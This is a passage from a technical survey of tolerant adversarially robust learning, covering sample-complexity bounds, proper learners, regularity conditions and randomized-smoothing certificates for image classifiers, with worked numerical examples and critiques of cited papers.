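1. Choose a grid fine enough that every point of the space lies within γr of a grid point. Let C(x) be the grid points in V(x).
2. Run RERM under C to obtain ĥ.
3. Label each new input z with the label that ĥ gives to the grid point nearest z.

The usual training sample has label 0 at 1 and 3 and label 1 at 6 and 9. Let r = 1 and γ = 1/4, with grid points at all multiples of 1/2. The grid points within 1.25 of the example at 3 run from 2 to 4, and those within 1.25 of the example at 6 run from 5 to 7. RERM under C can therefore return the threshold 4.1, which correctly labels every grid point within 1.25 of a training example. This threshold fails under V, because the example at 3 can move to 4.2. Rounding then gives label 0 to inputs nearest 4 and label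 1 to inputs nearest 4.5, which moves the boundary to 4.25. Under U, the example at 3 can move only as far as 4, so it is still labelled correctly.

The same chain of inequalities holds when the rounded classifier replaces the smoothed one. If the attacker moves x to z, the grid point nearest z is within γr of z, so it is within (1 + γ)r of x and belongs to C(x). If the rounded classifier is wrong at z, then ĥ is wrong at that grid point. This argument uses distances but not volumes. Each prediction also evaluates ĥ only once, whereas smoothing has to estimate a majority from many random points.

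Ashtiani and colleagues describe the sample complexity as slightly better because the log d term disappears, but a cubic grid adds an n·log n term in Euclidean space. The grid's diagonals lengthen as the dimension n grows, so its spacing has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The bound then contains n·(log(1 + 1/γ) + log n) instead of log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ). With d = n = 10, this removes a term of 2.3 and adds one of at most 23.

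A less regular set of points avoids the extra term. If the learner takes as many points as possible that are more than γr apart, every point of the space lies within γr of one of them, and V(x) contains at most (3 + 2/γ)^n of these points. The logarithm of this bound is 31 in the ten-dimensional example. However, finding the nearest point, which is easy on a cubic grid, may be hard in an irregular set.

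### A cover from online learning

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) arrives at a similar bound from online learning, in which an opponent chooses the examples and presents them one at a time. Even thresholds on a line are unlearnable here, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The paper therefore compares the learner with a weaker benchmark, the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes if the opponent can also shift each input it receives by up to a distance s. The learner sees the unshifted inputs.

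The algorithm chooses a finite cover Z, a set of points such that every input lies within s of one of them. H can label the points of Z in at most (e|Z|/d)^d ways, and each labelling serves as one expert. The learner rounds every input to a nearby point of Z, predicts with a randomly chosen expert, and lowers the weight of every expert that was wrong. Over T rounds, it makes on average at most

√(T·d·log(e|Z|/d))

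more mistakes than the benchmark. The rounding is harmless because a hypothesis that is correct throughout the ball around an input is also correct at the nearby point of Z.

Montasser and colleagues obtain a result for tolerant robust learning as a corollary, but the cover also gives a bound directly. With s = γr, rounding turns H into a finite class of at most N = (e|Z|/d)^d classifiers. Each one's loss under U is at most the loss under V of the hypothesis it came from, by the same argument as for the grid. On realizable data, RERM over these N classifiers needs only (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, by the same calculation as in the compression bound.

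This bound has explicit constants and no hidden logarithmic factors, but Z must cover the whole space instead of one perturbation set. If all inputs, including attacked ones, lie in a ball of radius R, a cover needs at most (1 + 2R/(γr))^n points. The factor n·ln(1 + 1/γ) becomes n·ln(1 + 2R/(γr)). For R = 100r, γ = 0.1 and n = 10, this raises it from about 24 to 76. RERM-and-smooth has no such dependence on how widely the data are spread.

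In the online setting, the mistake bound has to depend on the size of the cover. Suppose a line contains 1,024 separate intervals, and every threshold in a class gives a single label throughout each interval. An opponent can force ten mistakes by binary search, even though moving an input within its interval never changes the label a threshold gives it. Montasser and colleagues build such classes of any VC dimension in any metric space with room for enough separate balls, and obtain a lower bound that nearly matches the algorithm's mistake bound. The difficulty comes from the opponent's control over the sequence rather than from d\*, since these classes have dual VC dimension at most 1. With random examples, the number needed to learn the same thresholds does not depend on the number of intervals.

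For particular classes, a bound that depends on the product of d and n can also be looser than necessary. The VC dimension of half-spaces is about n, so the general online bound has a term that grows like n² under the square root. Covering the half-spaces instead of the inputs reduces this term to n. In robust learning from random examples, tolerance is not needed to reduce the sample size for half-spaces, because plain RERM is enough against norm-ball perturbations.

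### Attackers with random noise

Smoothed analysis offers another way to interpret tolerance. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice despite its slow worst cases, by adding a little random noise to the worst-case input. In online learning, similar noise makes the VC dimension the relevant measure instead of the larger Littlestone dimension. Ashtiani and colleagues apply the idea to robust learning in a 2025 paper. Their smoothed adversary chooses a point z in U(x), but the classifier receives a random point of W(z).

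Learning against this adversary is closely related to tolerant robust learning but not identical to it, although they write that the two are exactly the same. The smoothed loss of h on an example is the highest probability of error that the adversary can achieve. Every point of W(z) lies in V(x), so the smoothed loss is at most the loss under V. In the other direction, if the smoothed classifier errs at z, then h errs on at least half of W(z), so the loss of the smoothed classifier under U is at most twice the smoothed loss of h. In effect, the defender adds the noise that would otherwise be imposed on a smoothed adversary.

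An adversary with noise hits an isolated exceptional point with probability zero, so such points affect the loss under V but not the smoothed loss. Noise does not remove the difficulty with borderline inputs. In the earlier example with inputs at −1 and 1 and shifts of less than 1, the adversary can shift either input almost to 0 before the noise is added. If the noise is up to 0.1 in either direction, a threshold at 0 errs about half the time on each input, and a threshold at 0.05 errs about 75% of the time on one and 25% on the other. Every threshold has a smoothed loss of about 1/2, the same as opt(V) for γ = 0.1.

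Bounds for smoothed online learning depend on the logarithm of the noise's density relative to a fixed background distribution. Uniform noise in a ball of radius γr is (R/(γr))^n times as dense as a uniform distribution over a ball of radius R, so the bounds again include a factor of n log(R/(γr)).

### Examples against training runs

For classes with a large dual VC dimension, these bounds were a large improvement in 2023 on the best bounds known without tolerance, but the 2026 bounds changed that comparison. The next table uses d = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 on realizable data, and omits constants, the term for δ and other logarithmic factors. The last column is for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

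| Learner | RERM calls | Examples, n = 10 | Examples, n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | none | 2.6 trillion | about 10^818 |
| Tolerant compression | at least one per boosting round | 2,400 | 188,000 |
| RERM-and-smooth | 1 | 2,600 | 188,000 |
| RERM-and-discretize, cubic grid | 1 | 4,700 | 710,000 |
| Bagging without tolerance | on the order of d\*, up to 2,047 | 100 | 100 |

Montasser points out that bagging removes the dependence on both the dimension and the tolerance. Its guarantee is also stronger, because opt(U) is never greater than opt(V). Hanneke and Shaeiri note that the tolerant results, unlike their own bounds, rely on a gap between the two perturbation types. So a user who wants to train on fewer examples has no reason to accept tolerance.

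Tolerance can still reduce the number of training runs, since RERM-and-smooth trains and stores one model, while bagging may need on the order of d\* models. The reduction is small for classes such as linear classifiers, where d\* is about d. Prediction with RERM-and-smooth also requires repeated evaluations of ĥ. On an example where ĥ makes no mistake on C(x), ĥ is wrong on less than a third of every W(z), so 83 random evaluations give the correct majority with 99% confidence, as for perturb-and-smooth.

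It also seems possible to combine tolerance with bagging. Suppose the learner bags RERM under V. By Montasser's analysis, for all but a small share of examples, more than 3/4 of the full vote is correct at every point of V(x). At any given point of V(x) for such an example, a random selection of N voters has a wrong majority with probability at most e^(−N/8). Without tolerance, N depends on d\* because the selection must be correct at all the points. Tolerance allows the selection to be wrong on a fraction λ of V(x), since smoothing corrects those errors. By Markov's inequality, 8·ln(1/(λεδ)) voters are enough to keep the additional loss below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

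For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 in ten dimensions, this gives 256 voters, regardless of d\*. The number of examples stays on the order of d/ε. Tolerance would then replace d\* with roughly n·log(1 + 1/γ) in the number of RERM calls, without the larger sample that a single call requires.

### Does the lower bound on RERM calls apply to balls?

Montasser's lower bound of d\* calls is relevant to these learners, even though its attacker can move an example to an arbitrary set of abstract points and tolerance usually concerns balls. A suitable distance turns those sets into balls. Let the distance between an example and each point the attacker can move it to be 1, and let every other pair of different points be at distance 2. The triangle inequality holds because no distance exceeds 1 + 1. The ball of radius 1 around an example then contains only the example and the points the attacker can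 move it to.

The construction needs one adjustment because a ball contains its own centre. A robust hypothesis must therefore label the original example correctly, but Montasser's hypotheses give all the original examples the same label. The fix is to make two copies of each example, one that every hypothesis labels 0 and one that every hypothesis labels 1. Both copies exist for every set of options, so a learner can't use them to infer the correct labels of the attacker's points. The rest of the proof appears to hold, so the lower bound also holds for balls in some metric spaces.

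A tolerance of γ < 1 does not help in these spaces. No distance lies strictly between 1 and 2, so a ball of radius 1 + γ is the same as a ball of radius 1. Smoothing has no effect either, because a ball of radius γ contains only its centre.

This does not contradict the guarantee for RERM-and-smooth. The spaces have a very high doubling dimension, which grows with the number of examples the class is built to defeat, so RERM-and-smooth always requires a larger sample than that. In Euclidean space with fixed n and γ > 0, one call is enough once the sample is large enough, so no such lower bound can hold. The construction leaves open the case of Euclidean space without tolerance, where each ball also contains a continuum of other points that the hypotheses would have to label.

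So if γ < 1, no learner that calls RERM only once can have a sample size independent of the dimension in every metric space. Like Montasser's theorem, this result assumes that the learner can identify the class only through RERM.

### Equal smoothing and attack radii

Ashtiani and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a learner could avoid the dependence on n when γ = 1. They had reason to hope so because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had obtained a dimension-free bound for a comparable tolerance in 2021, although their learner sees the attacked test inputs before labelling them. The 2025 proofs depend on n because they compare W(z) with V(x), which gives a factor of 2^n inside the logarithm even at γ = 1. If they could compare W(z) with U(x) instead, the factor would be (1/γ)^n, which equals 1. At γ = 1 the smoothing ball has the same radius as the attack, so W(z) contains the original input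 x wherever in U(x) the attacker moves it.

The 2026 bounds answer the question for the number of examples, since the number bagging needs does not depend on n for any γ. They do not provide a learner that needs only one RERM call. The space with distances 1 and 2 does not rule out such a learner, because at γ = 1 every reference ball is the entire space. Only a constant hypothesis can then have zero loss under V, so the realizable problem becomes trivial.

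## When a tolerant learner can output a member of the hypothesis class

Bagging outputs a vote and RERM-and-smooth outputs a smoothed classifier, and neither output has to belong to H. The output may therefore lack the properties the user chose H for. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) gives the example of decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of simple tests. People can read a small tree, and evaluating a tree of depth 10 takes about 10 steps. If the class of trees has VC dimension 10, Montasser's learner may have to store on the order of 2,047 trees, too many for a person to read, and evaluate all of them for every prediction.

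Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) add in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that proper learners are often simpler to implement and closer to current practice. For example, gradient descent on a neural network returns a single network with the chosen architecture.

A proper output can also be easier to certify. Five queries determine whether an attacker confined to the diamond can change the label of a half-plane classifier. They are not enough for a majority vote of three half-planes, because a narrow wedge of the other label can cross a side of the diamond without touching a corner.

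### A class that tolerance does not help

Ashtiani and colleagues (2025) prove that some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper tolerant learner, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls and the data are tolerantly realizable. They adapt the 2019 construction by replacing each of its isolated exceptional points with an infinite sequence.

The construction starts with n centres on a line, far enough apart that their reference balls do not overlap. Each subset of the centres gets its own prime number p and its own hypothesis. Near every centre in the subset, the hypothesis gives the label 1 to the points at distances r/p, r/p², r/p³ and so on to the right. It labels everything else 0. With r = 1 and centres at 0 and 10, the class is:

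| Vulnerable centres | Prime | Points labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | none |
| 0 | 3 | 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, … |
| 10 | 5 | 10 + 1/5, 10 + 1/25, … |
| 0 and 10 | 7 | 1/7, 1/49, … and 10 + 1/7, 10 + 1/49, … |

Powers of different primes are never equal, so at most one hypothesis gives the label 1 to any particular point, and the VC dimension is 1.

Because the sequences converge to the centres, a hypothesis that is vulnerable at 0 has points labelled 1 arbitrarily close to 0, and its loss there is the same at radius 1.1, 1 or 0.001. The losses under U and V are therefore equal, so the tolerant problem is exactly as hard as the original one. A single exceptional point well inside U(x) would have the same effect for one fixed pair of radii, but the sequences make the class hard however small the radius is.

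The rest of the proof counts centres, as in 2019. The data are uniform over an unknown half of the n centres, all with label 0, and a proper learner that has seen too few of them is likely to return a hypothesis that is vulnerable at many of the rest. To rule out every sample size, Ashtiani and colleagues place a copy of the construction for each n in its own interval and take the union of the classes. As written, this last step has a gap. A hypothesis built for one interval labels every other interval 0, so a learner could return it and have zero loss on the data in those intervals. The 2019 construction avoided this problem by making each hypothesis vulnerable on the data for every other sample size, and the same repair works here. If each interval has one extra prime, and the hypotheses built for other intervals label that prime's sequence 1 near every centre, the gap is closed and the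 VC dimension is still 1.

Smoothing removes these sequences, as it does isolated points, because they have zero length. RERM-and-smooth outputs the constant classifier 0 whichever of the original hypotheses RERM returns for a given n. This classifier has zero loss but does not belong to the class. Ashtiani and colleagues call their learner "almost proper" because its output is a smoothed version of a member of H. In this example, the smoothed and original hypotheses differ only on a set of zero length, but this can change the adversarial loss on a centre from 1 to 0. Smoothing does not change a half-space, because the majority label in a ball is the label of its centre, so RERM-and-smooth is proper for half-spaces.

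### Linear classifiers with strange perturbation sets

The hypotheses in that class are artificial, but proper learning can also fail for linear classifiers if the perturbation sets are strange enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose decision boundary passes within distance W of the origin. Without this limit, a learner could move the boundary far away and give all the data the same label.

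The construction uses a circle in the plane, centered at the origin, with a radius slightly greater than W. Every allowed boundary crosses this circle, so every classifier gives the label 1 to some part of it. A boundary at distance exactly W cuts off only a short arc, and many such arcs fit around the circle without overlapping. The circle is divided into pieces, one for each group of m inputs out of 3m, so that each piece contains one of these arcs. The perturbation set of an input consists of all the pieces whose group includes that input. Every input has the label 0.

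Every classifier the learner can return labels part of some piece 1, which makes it vulnerable at all m inputs in that piece's group. For each group, some classifier is vulnerable at exactly those m inputs. The counting argument from 2019 then applies, so for some realizable distribution, a proper learner with m examples has a loss above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Every allowed boundary also crosses every wider circle, so a series of such circles covers all values of m.

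For m = 10, there are 30 inputs and about 30 million pieces, and each perturbation set is a union of about 10 million of those pieces. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that such sets are unlikely to occur in practice. Cullina and colleagues showed in 2018 that RERM learns half-spaces without tolerance when the perturbation sets are closed, convex and symmetric.

Tolerance removes this obstacle, but partly by weakening the guarantee the learner must meet. Suppose the pieces of each set U(x) are scattered around the circle, and the reference type V adds every point within distance s of U(x). Once s exceeds the gaps between the pieces, V(x) contains the whole circle for every input. Every allowed classifier then has loss 1 under V, so any output satisfies the tolerant guarantee.

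### Regular classes and a random radius

To rule out isolated exceptions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues require the class to be regular. A class is α-regular if, for every hypothesis and every point x, some closed ball of radius α contains x and has a single label throughout. The ball need not be centred at x, so the condition can hold even for points next to the decision boundary. Half-spaces are α-regular for every α. A class whose hypotheses label discs of radius R as 1 is α-regular for α up to R. The class built from prime numbers is not regular for any α, because every ball around a point labelled 1 also contains points labelled 0.

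Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow perturbation sets of any shape, so they measure tolerance by the distance s rather than by a ratio of radii. They write this distance as γ, which is easy to confuse with the ratio γ that Ashtiani and colleagues use. If U(x) is a ball of radius 0.03 and γ = 0.1, then V(x) has radius 0.13 under the first definition and 0.033 under the second.

Their learner, TolRERM, takes three steps:

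1. Let a = εδs/7, and draw a distance t uniformly at random between a and s.
2. Run RERM on the training sample with every perturbation set enlarged by t.
3. Output the resulting hypothesis.

For a regular class of VC dimension d in n dimensions, the number of examples that suffices is on the order of

d·n·log(nD/(εδs))/ε²,

where D is the largest diameter of any perturbation set. For d = n = 10, D = 2, s = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 122,000, ignoring constants. The corresponding figure for RERM-and-smooth on agnostic data is about 26,000, but its output may lie outside H.

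The proof again uses a finite perturbation type C. Let U_t be U with every set enlarged by t, and cover U_t(x) with balls of radius a/2. C(x) contains the centres that lie in U_t(x). Suppose a hypothesis errs at a point z in the slightly smaller set U_(t−a)(x). By regularity, it errs on a ball of radius a/2 that contains z. That ball lies inside U_t(x) and contains a point of C(x), so the hypothesis errs there too. The loss under C therefore lies between the losses under U_(t−a) and U_t. Since C(x) is finite, RERM generalizes under C. Regularity thus replaces the smoothing step in RERM-and-smooth, and it needs to hold only at a very small scale, with a/2 about 0.000007 in the numerical example.

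The radius is random because the proof compares the lowest sample loss under U_t with the lowest under U_(t−a), and these could differ a lot if many examples lie at a critical distance from the boundary. The lowest loss can only rise as the sets grow and never exceeds 1, so it can rise sharply at only a few radii. On average, it rises by at most a/(s − a) between t − a and t, which is 1/6,999 in the example. By Markov's inequality, the rise exceeds ε/3 with probability at most 0.43%, within the permitted δ/2.

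### Is the random radius necessary?

Raman and colleagues prove a tolerant guarantee for RERM at a fixed radius. Their key lemma, sandwich uniform convergence, requires only some loss that lies between the losses under U and V and whose values on the sample and on fresh data are nearly equal for all hypotheses at once. The learner runs RERM under V, and the proof follows the earlier argument for RERM-and-smooth on agnostic data, without the smoothing step.

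For the regular classes of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the intermediate loss can come from a cover with balls of radius s/2. The logarithm in the bound then falls from log(nD/(εδs)) to about log(D/s), which reduces the sample size in the example from 122,000 to about 30,000. The class must be regular at radius s/2, which is 0.05 in the example. If it is regular only at a smaller radius, a finer cover works but makes the logarithm larger.

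So the random radius seems unnecessary for the tolerant guarantee. However, the proof for TolRERM appears to give something stronger than its theorem states. With probability about 1 − δ,

L(ĥ; U_(t−a)) ≤ opt(U_(t−a)) + ε.

Both sides use the same perturbation type, so at the randomly chosen radius the learner needs no tolerance at all.

In the earlier example with inputs at −1 and 1, suppose the attacker can shift inputs by up to 0.95 and s is 0.1. At the reference radius of 1.05, every threshold fails on at least one input, so the benchmark is 1/2 and RERM under V may return a threshold that leaves one input open to attack. TolRERM draws a radius between 0.95 and 1.05, which is below 1 about half the time. When it is, and the sample contains both inputs, RERM has to return a threshold that protects both at radius 0.95.

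### Conditions on the perturbations

Raman and colleagues state the tolerant problem the other way round, with the benchmark at the original perturbation type and the evaluation at a smaller one, but the two versions are mathematically equivalent. They give several conditions under which RERM at the larger type succeeds. One is that the adversarial loss class for the smaller type has finite VC dimension. This condition adds little, because it already lets RERM at the smaller type succeed without tolerance.

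A more useful condition is that k perturbations from V are enough to expose every hypothesis vulnerable under U. RERM then needs on the order of (d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. To find such a list, Raman and colleagues extend regularity from balls of points to balls of perturbations. Suppose that U lets an attacker rotate an image by up to 10 degrees in either direction and that V allows up to 12. Suppose also that a hypothesis that errs at an angle within 10 degrees errs throughout some 2-degree interval containing that angle. Then the 13 angles from −12 to 12 in steps of 2 are enough, because every such interval contains one of them. The factor log k is about 2.6, regardless of the number of pixels in the image.

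Raman and colleagues work out an example for half-spaces with boundaries through the origin. When the reference radius is three times the actual one, log k is proportional to n. Half-spaces do not need tolerance against norm balls, so the example mainly illustrates the definition.

### Access to unknown perturbation sets

TolRERM needs a subroutine that performs RERM for any enlargement t. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, in general, random perturbations of each input cannot replace this subroutine when no description of the perturbation sets is available. Their lower bound is on the order of (D/s)^n draws, and it comes from two sets that may or may not have small overlapping bumps. In ten dimensions, with s equal to 1% of D, a single draw lands in a bump with probability at most 7 × 10^−15. More labelled examples do not help, because the learner in this construction already knows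 the data distribution. But one RERM call on the two inputs is enough, since it returns the midway classifier exactly when there are no bumps.

Training on randomly perturbed copies therefore cannot in general replace a search for the worst perturbation, even with tolerance. The learner needs either a description of the perturbation sets or a subroutine that searches them.

The lower bound also depends on properness, because its proof assumes that the learner returns one of the two linear classifiers in H. The bumps extend s/2 past the midpoint. A learner that could place the boundary a distance s to one side of the midpoint would have zero loss without the bumps and a loss of 1/2 with them, so it would match the benchmark in both cases without any draws.

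### How restrictive regularity is

A smooth decision boundary makes a classifier regular. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure smoothness by the reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the boundary. A boundary with reach α gives an α/2-regular classifier. For a circle, the reach is its radius. In general, the reach is small if the boundary bends sharply or if two parts of it come close together, and zero if the boundary has a corner.

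Corners are common in practice. A decision tree that assigns label 1 when two features are both at least 0 has a corner at the origin. Every disc that contains the origin also contains points labelled 0, so the tree is not regular for any α. Neural networks with ReLU activations, which compute piecewise linear functions, usually have corners too. Read literally, the definition excludes the most familiar classes for which a user might want a proper learner.

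The proofs still work at corners, because the ball of errors they need must be near the attacked point but does not have to contain it. At the right-angled corner, a disc of radius 0.41a fits inside the region labelled 1, with all its points within a of the corner. A slightly finer cover will detect the error, and the condition of Raman and colleagues on finite lists of perturbations already allows for this. Decision trees then qualify as long as none of their leaves covers too narrow a region. For ReLU networks, the user would have to limit how thin and how sharp the regions can be in every network in the class, which common restrictions such as a fixed architecture do not guarantee.

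*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) introduced regularity under the name "pseudo-certifiable robustness". It proves that, against an attacker confined to a norm ball of radius r, some classifier with the lowest possible adversarial loss is regular at radius r. The following argument gives part of the reason. Suppose a point z has the label 1, but every ball of radius r that contains z also contains a point labelled 0. Any input from which the attacker can reach z is then already vulnerable if its true label is 1, so changing the label of z to 0 does no harm on those inputs. The change can only help on inputs whose true label is 0. The theorem does not supply a proper learner, because it covers all classifiers and the changed classifier may lie outside H.

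Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that TolRERM still works for classes that are not regular if d in the bound is replaced with the largest VC dimension that the adversarial loss class has for balls of any fixed radius. This dimension is infinite for the class built from prime numbers, but finite for decision trees of a fixed size and ReLU networks of a fixed architecture. For these trees and networks, whether an attacker can change the label of x within a ball can be expressed using a bounded number of polynomial inequalities, and classical results in logic imply that sets defined this way have finite VC dimension. RERM therefore learns these classes properly against balls even without tolerance, although the dimension, and with it the number of examples, may be much larger than d suggests. Tolerance extends this result to perturbation sets of any shape, including those against which every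 proper learner of bounded linear classifiers fails.

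## Per-input certificates from randomized smoothing

A tolerant learner with an adversarial loss of at most 5% may leave 5% of future inputs open to attack, and we cannot tell from its guarantee which ones. A per-input certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every point within a stated distance R of a single input x. This requires no assumption about the data distribution or the hypothesis class, but there is no advance guarantee that R will be large, and some inputs have no certificate.

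Both guarantees rely on majority votes over nearby points. A classifier can label two points differently however close they are, but if their neighbourhoods mostly overlap, each label's vote share is nearly the same in both. A label with a clear majority around x therefore keeps its majority when x moves slightly.

### From a vote share to a radius

In 2019 Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea, now called randomized smoothing, to certify a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote share alone, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

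Their smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x and returns the label that the base classifier f is most likely to give. If f gives that label with probability p > 1/2, then g gives it at every point within Euclidean distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

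To prove this, suppose the attacker moves x by a distance s. The noisy points move with it, and the vote for the winning label drops the most if f's errors lie where the move adds the most probability. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. Its vote share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as s < R. This worst case also shows that p alone cannot justify a larger radius. If f is linear, smoothing does not change it, and R is the exact distance from x to the boundary.

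### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, p has no usable formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of x, usually 100, and guess the winning label.
2. Run f on N new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the label and the radius that the bound implies. Otherwise, abstain.

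Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and the label gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes. The lower bound on p is about 0.890, Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, and the certified radius is 0.61. If p were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

The number of copies also caps the radius, because even if all N copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/N).

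| Noisy copies N | Largest certifiable radius, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours (*RRISE*, 2026).

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid most of these queries. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions once on held-out data, using conformal methods. Conformal guarantees usually hold on average over inputs like the calibration data, so they are closer to a tolerant learner's guarantee than to a guarantee about one input. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the network near x with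 a linear approximation and report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. They say this preserves the formal guarantee, but their confidence bound comes from samples of the approximate vote distribution and does not account for the approximation error. It could therefore overstate the radius wherever the network is strongly nonlinear.

Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image. Their prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input to a point just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly even. The label of g does not change there, but the procedure that estimates it may abstain.

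### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, not to f, which may still change its label right next to x. A buyer can smooth a black-box classifier using only label queries, but must then use the smoothed version for every prediction. Certifying the seller's classifier itself is a different task and can be impossible with finitely many queries. Smoothing would remove the hidden grid of reversed labels described earlier.

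A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If f labels nearly every noisy copy of a dog image as a cat, the wrong label gets a large certified radius. Researchers therefore use a labelled test set to report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of examples that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. One minus this share is an upper bound on g's average adversarial loss on the test set, apart from the small chance that some certificates are wrong.

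In deployment, the system receives only the input z that the attacker submits. A certificate around z is still useful. If the attacker moved the original input by less than the certified radius R, the original lies inside the certified ball around z, so the system would have given it the same label as z.

### Measured certified accuracy

High certified accuracy requires a base classifier that is accurate on noisy images. In high dimension, these images look almost nothing like clean ones, so a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on noisy images, much as perturb-and-smooth trains on perturbed points. Many later systems instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier, often a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise.

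The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet against changes of bounded Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. All rows use α = 0.001. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) both combine a 552-million-parameter diffusion denoiser with a version of the image classifier BEiT.

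| Source and classifier | Noisy copies | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50, best σ for each r | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
| Sun and colleagues, BEiT, σ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, BEiT, σ = 1 | 10,000 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, fine-tuned BEiT, σ chosen for each input | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
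| Hedayatnia and colleagues, BEiT-v2, best σ for each r | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The 0% at radius 2 is due to the cap, since 10,000 copies with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.6. A larger σ raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognize. Sun and colleagues ease this trade-off with a second smoothed classifier that picks σ for each input. The certified radius is then the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ stays the same and the radius within which the label does. The second classifier raised the certification time on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 14 to 23 seconds per input.

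Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on the noise patterns the denoiser handles worst. Their ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so each has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. They certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1, using a ResNet-110 classifier and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that a large BEiT model is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images. With σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' BEiT system had a correct, certified majority on only 74.4% of images.

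These radii are small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1 can alter one pixel value by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image alters each by less than one level.

### Small changes to every pixel

Many studies consider an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel value by up to ε, so the perturbation set is a cube. The corners of the cube are at distance ε√n from x, where n is the number of pixel values, so a Euclidean certificate covers the whole cube only if its radius is at least ε√n. For ImageNet and ε = 8/255, a common choice, the required radius is 12.2. With a vote share of 0.89, σ would have to be about 10 to certify that radius, which is ten times the full range of a pixel value.

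In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that no other noise distribution avoids this growth if the certificate must hold for every base classifier. To keep every classifier from detecting a move, the noise must spread along the direction of the move over a distance comparable to the move's length. The cube has at least n/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which the attacker can move a distance proportional to ε√n. The noise must be wide in all of them, so for 99% of the pixels its variance must grow in proportion to ε²n. On CIFAR-10, where n is only 3,072, they certified 62.6% of images at ε = 2/255.

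*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved a related limit that holds even if the noise distribution varies with the input. If a method uses only vote shares and can still distinguish any two inputs at ℓ∞ distance 1, it can certify an ℓ∞ radius of at most the order of 1/√n. Gaussian noise already achieves this order. The limit therefore still applies when σ is chosen for each input, as in later work by Sun and colleagues. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels.

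The condition on distinguishing inputs seems strong for photographs, though Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1. An image classifier does not need to tell them apart, so noise that hides single pixels may do little harm. Cohen and colleagues had already observed that high-resolution images tolerate more noise. When an image doubles in width and height, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. But √n also doubles, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

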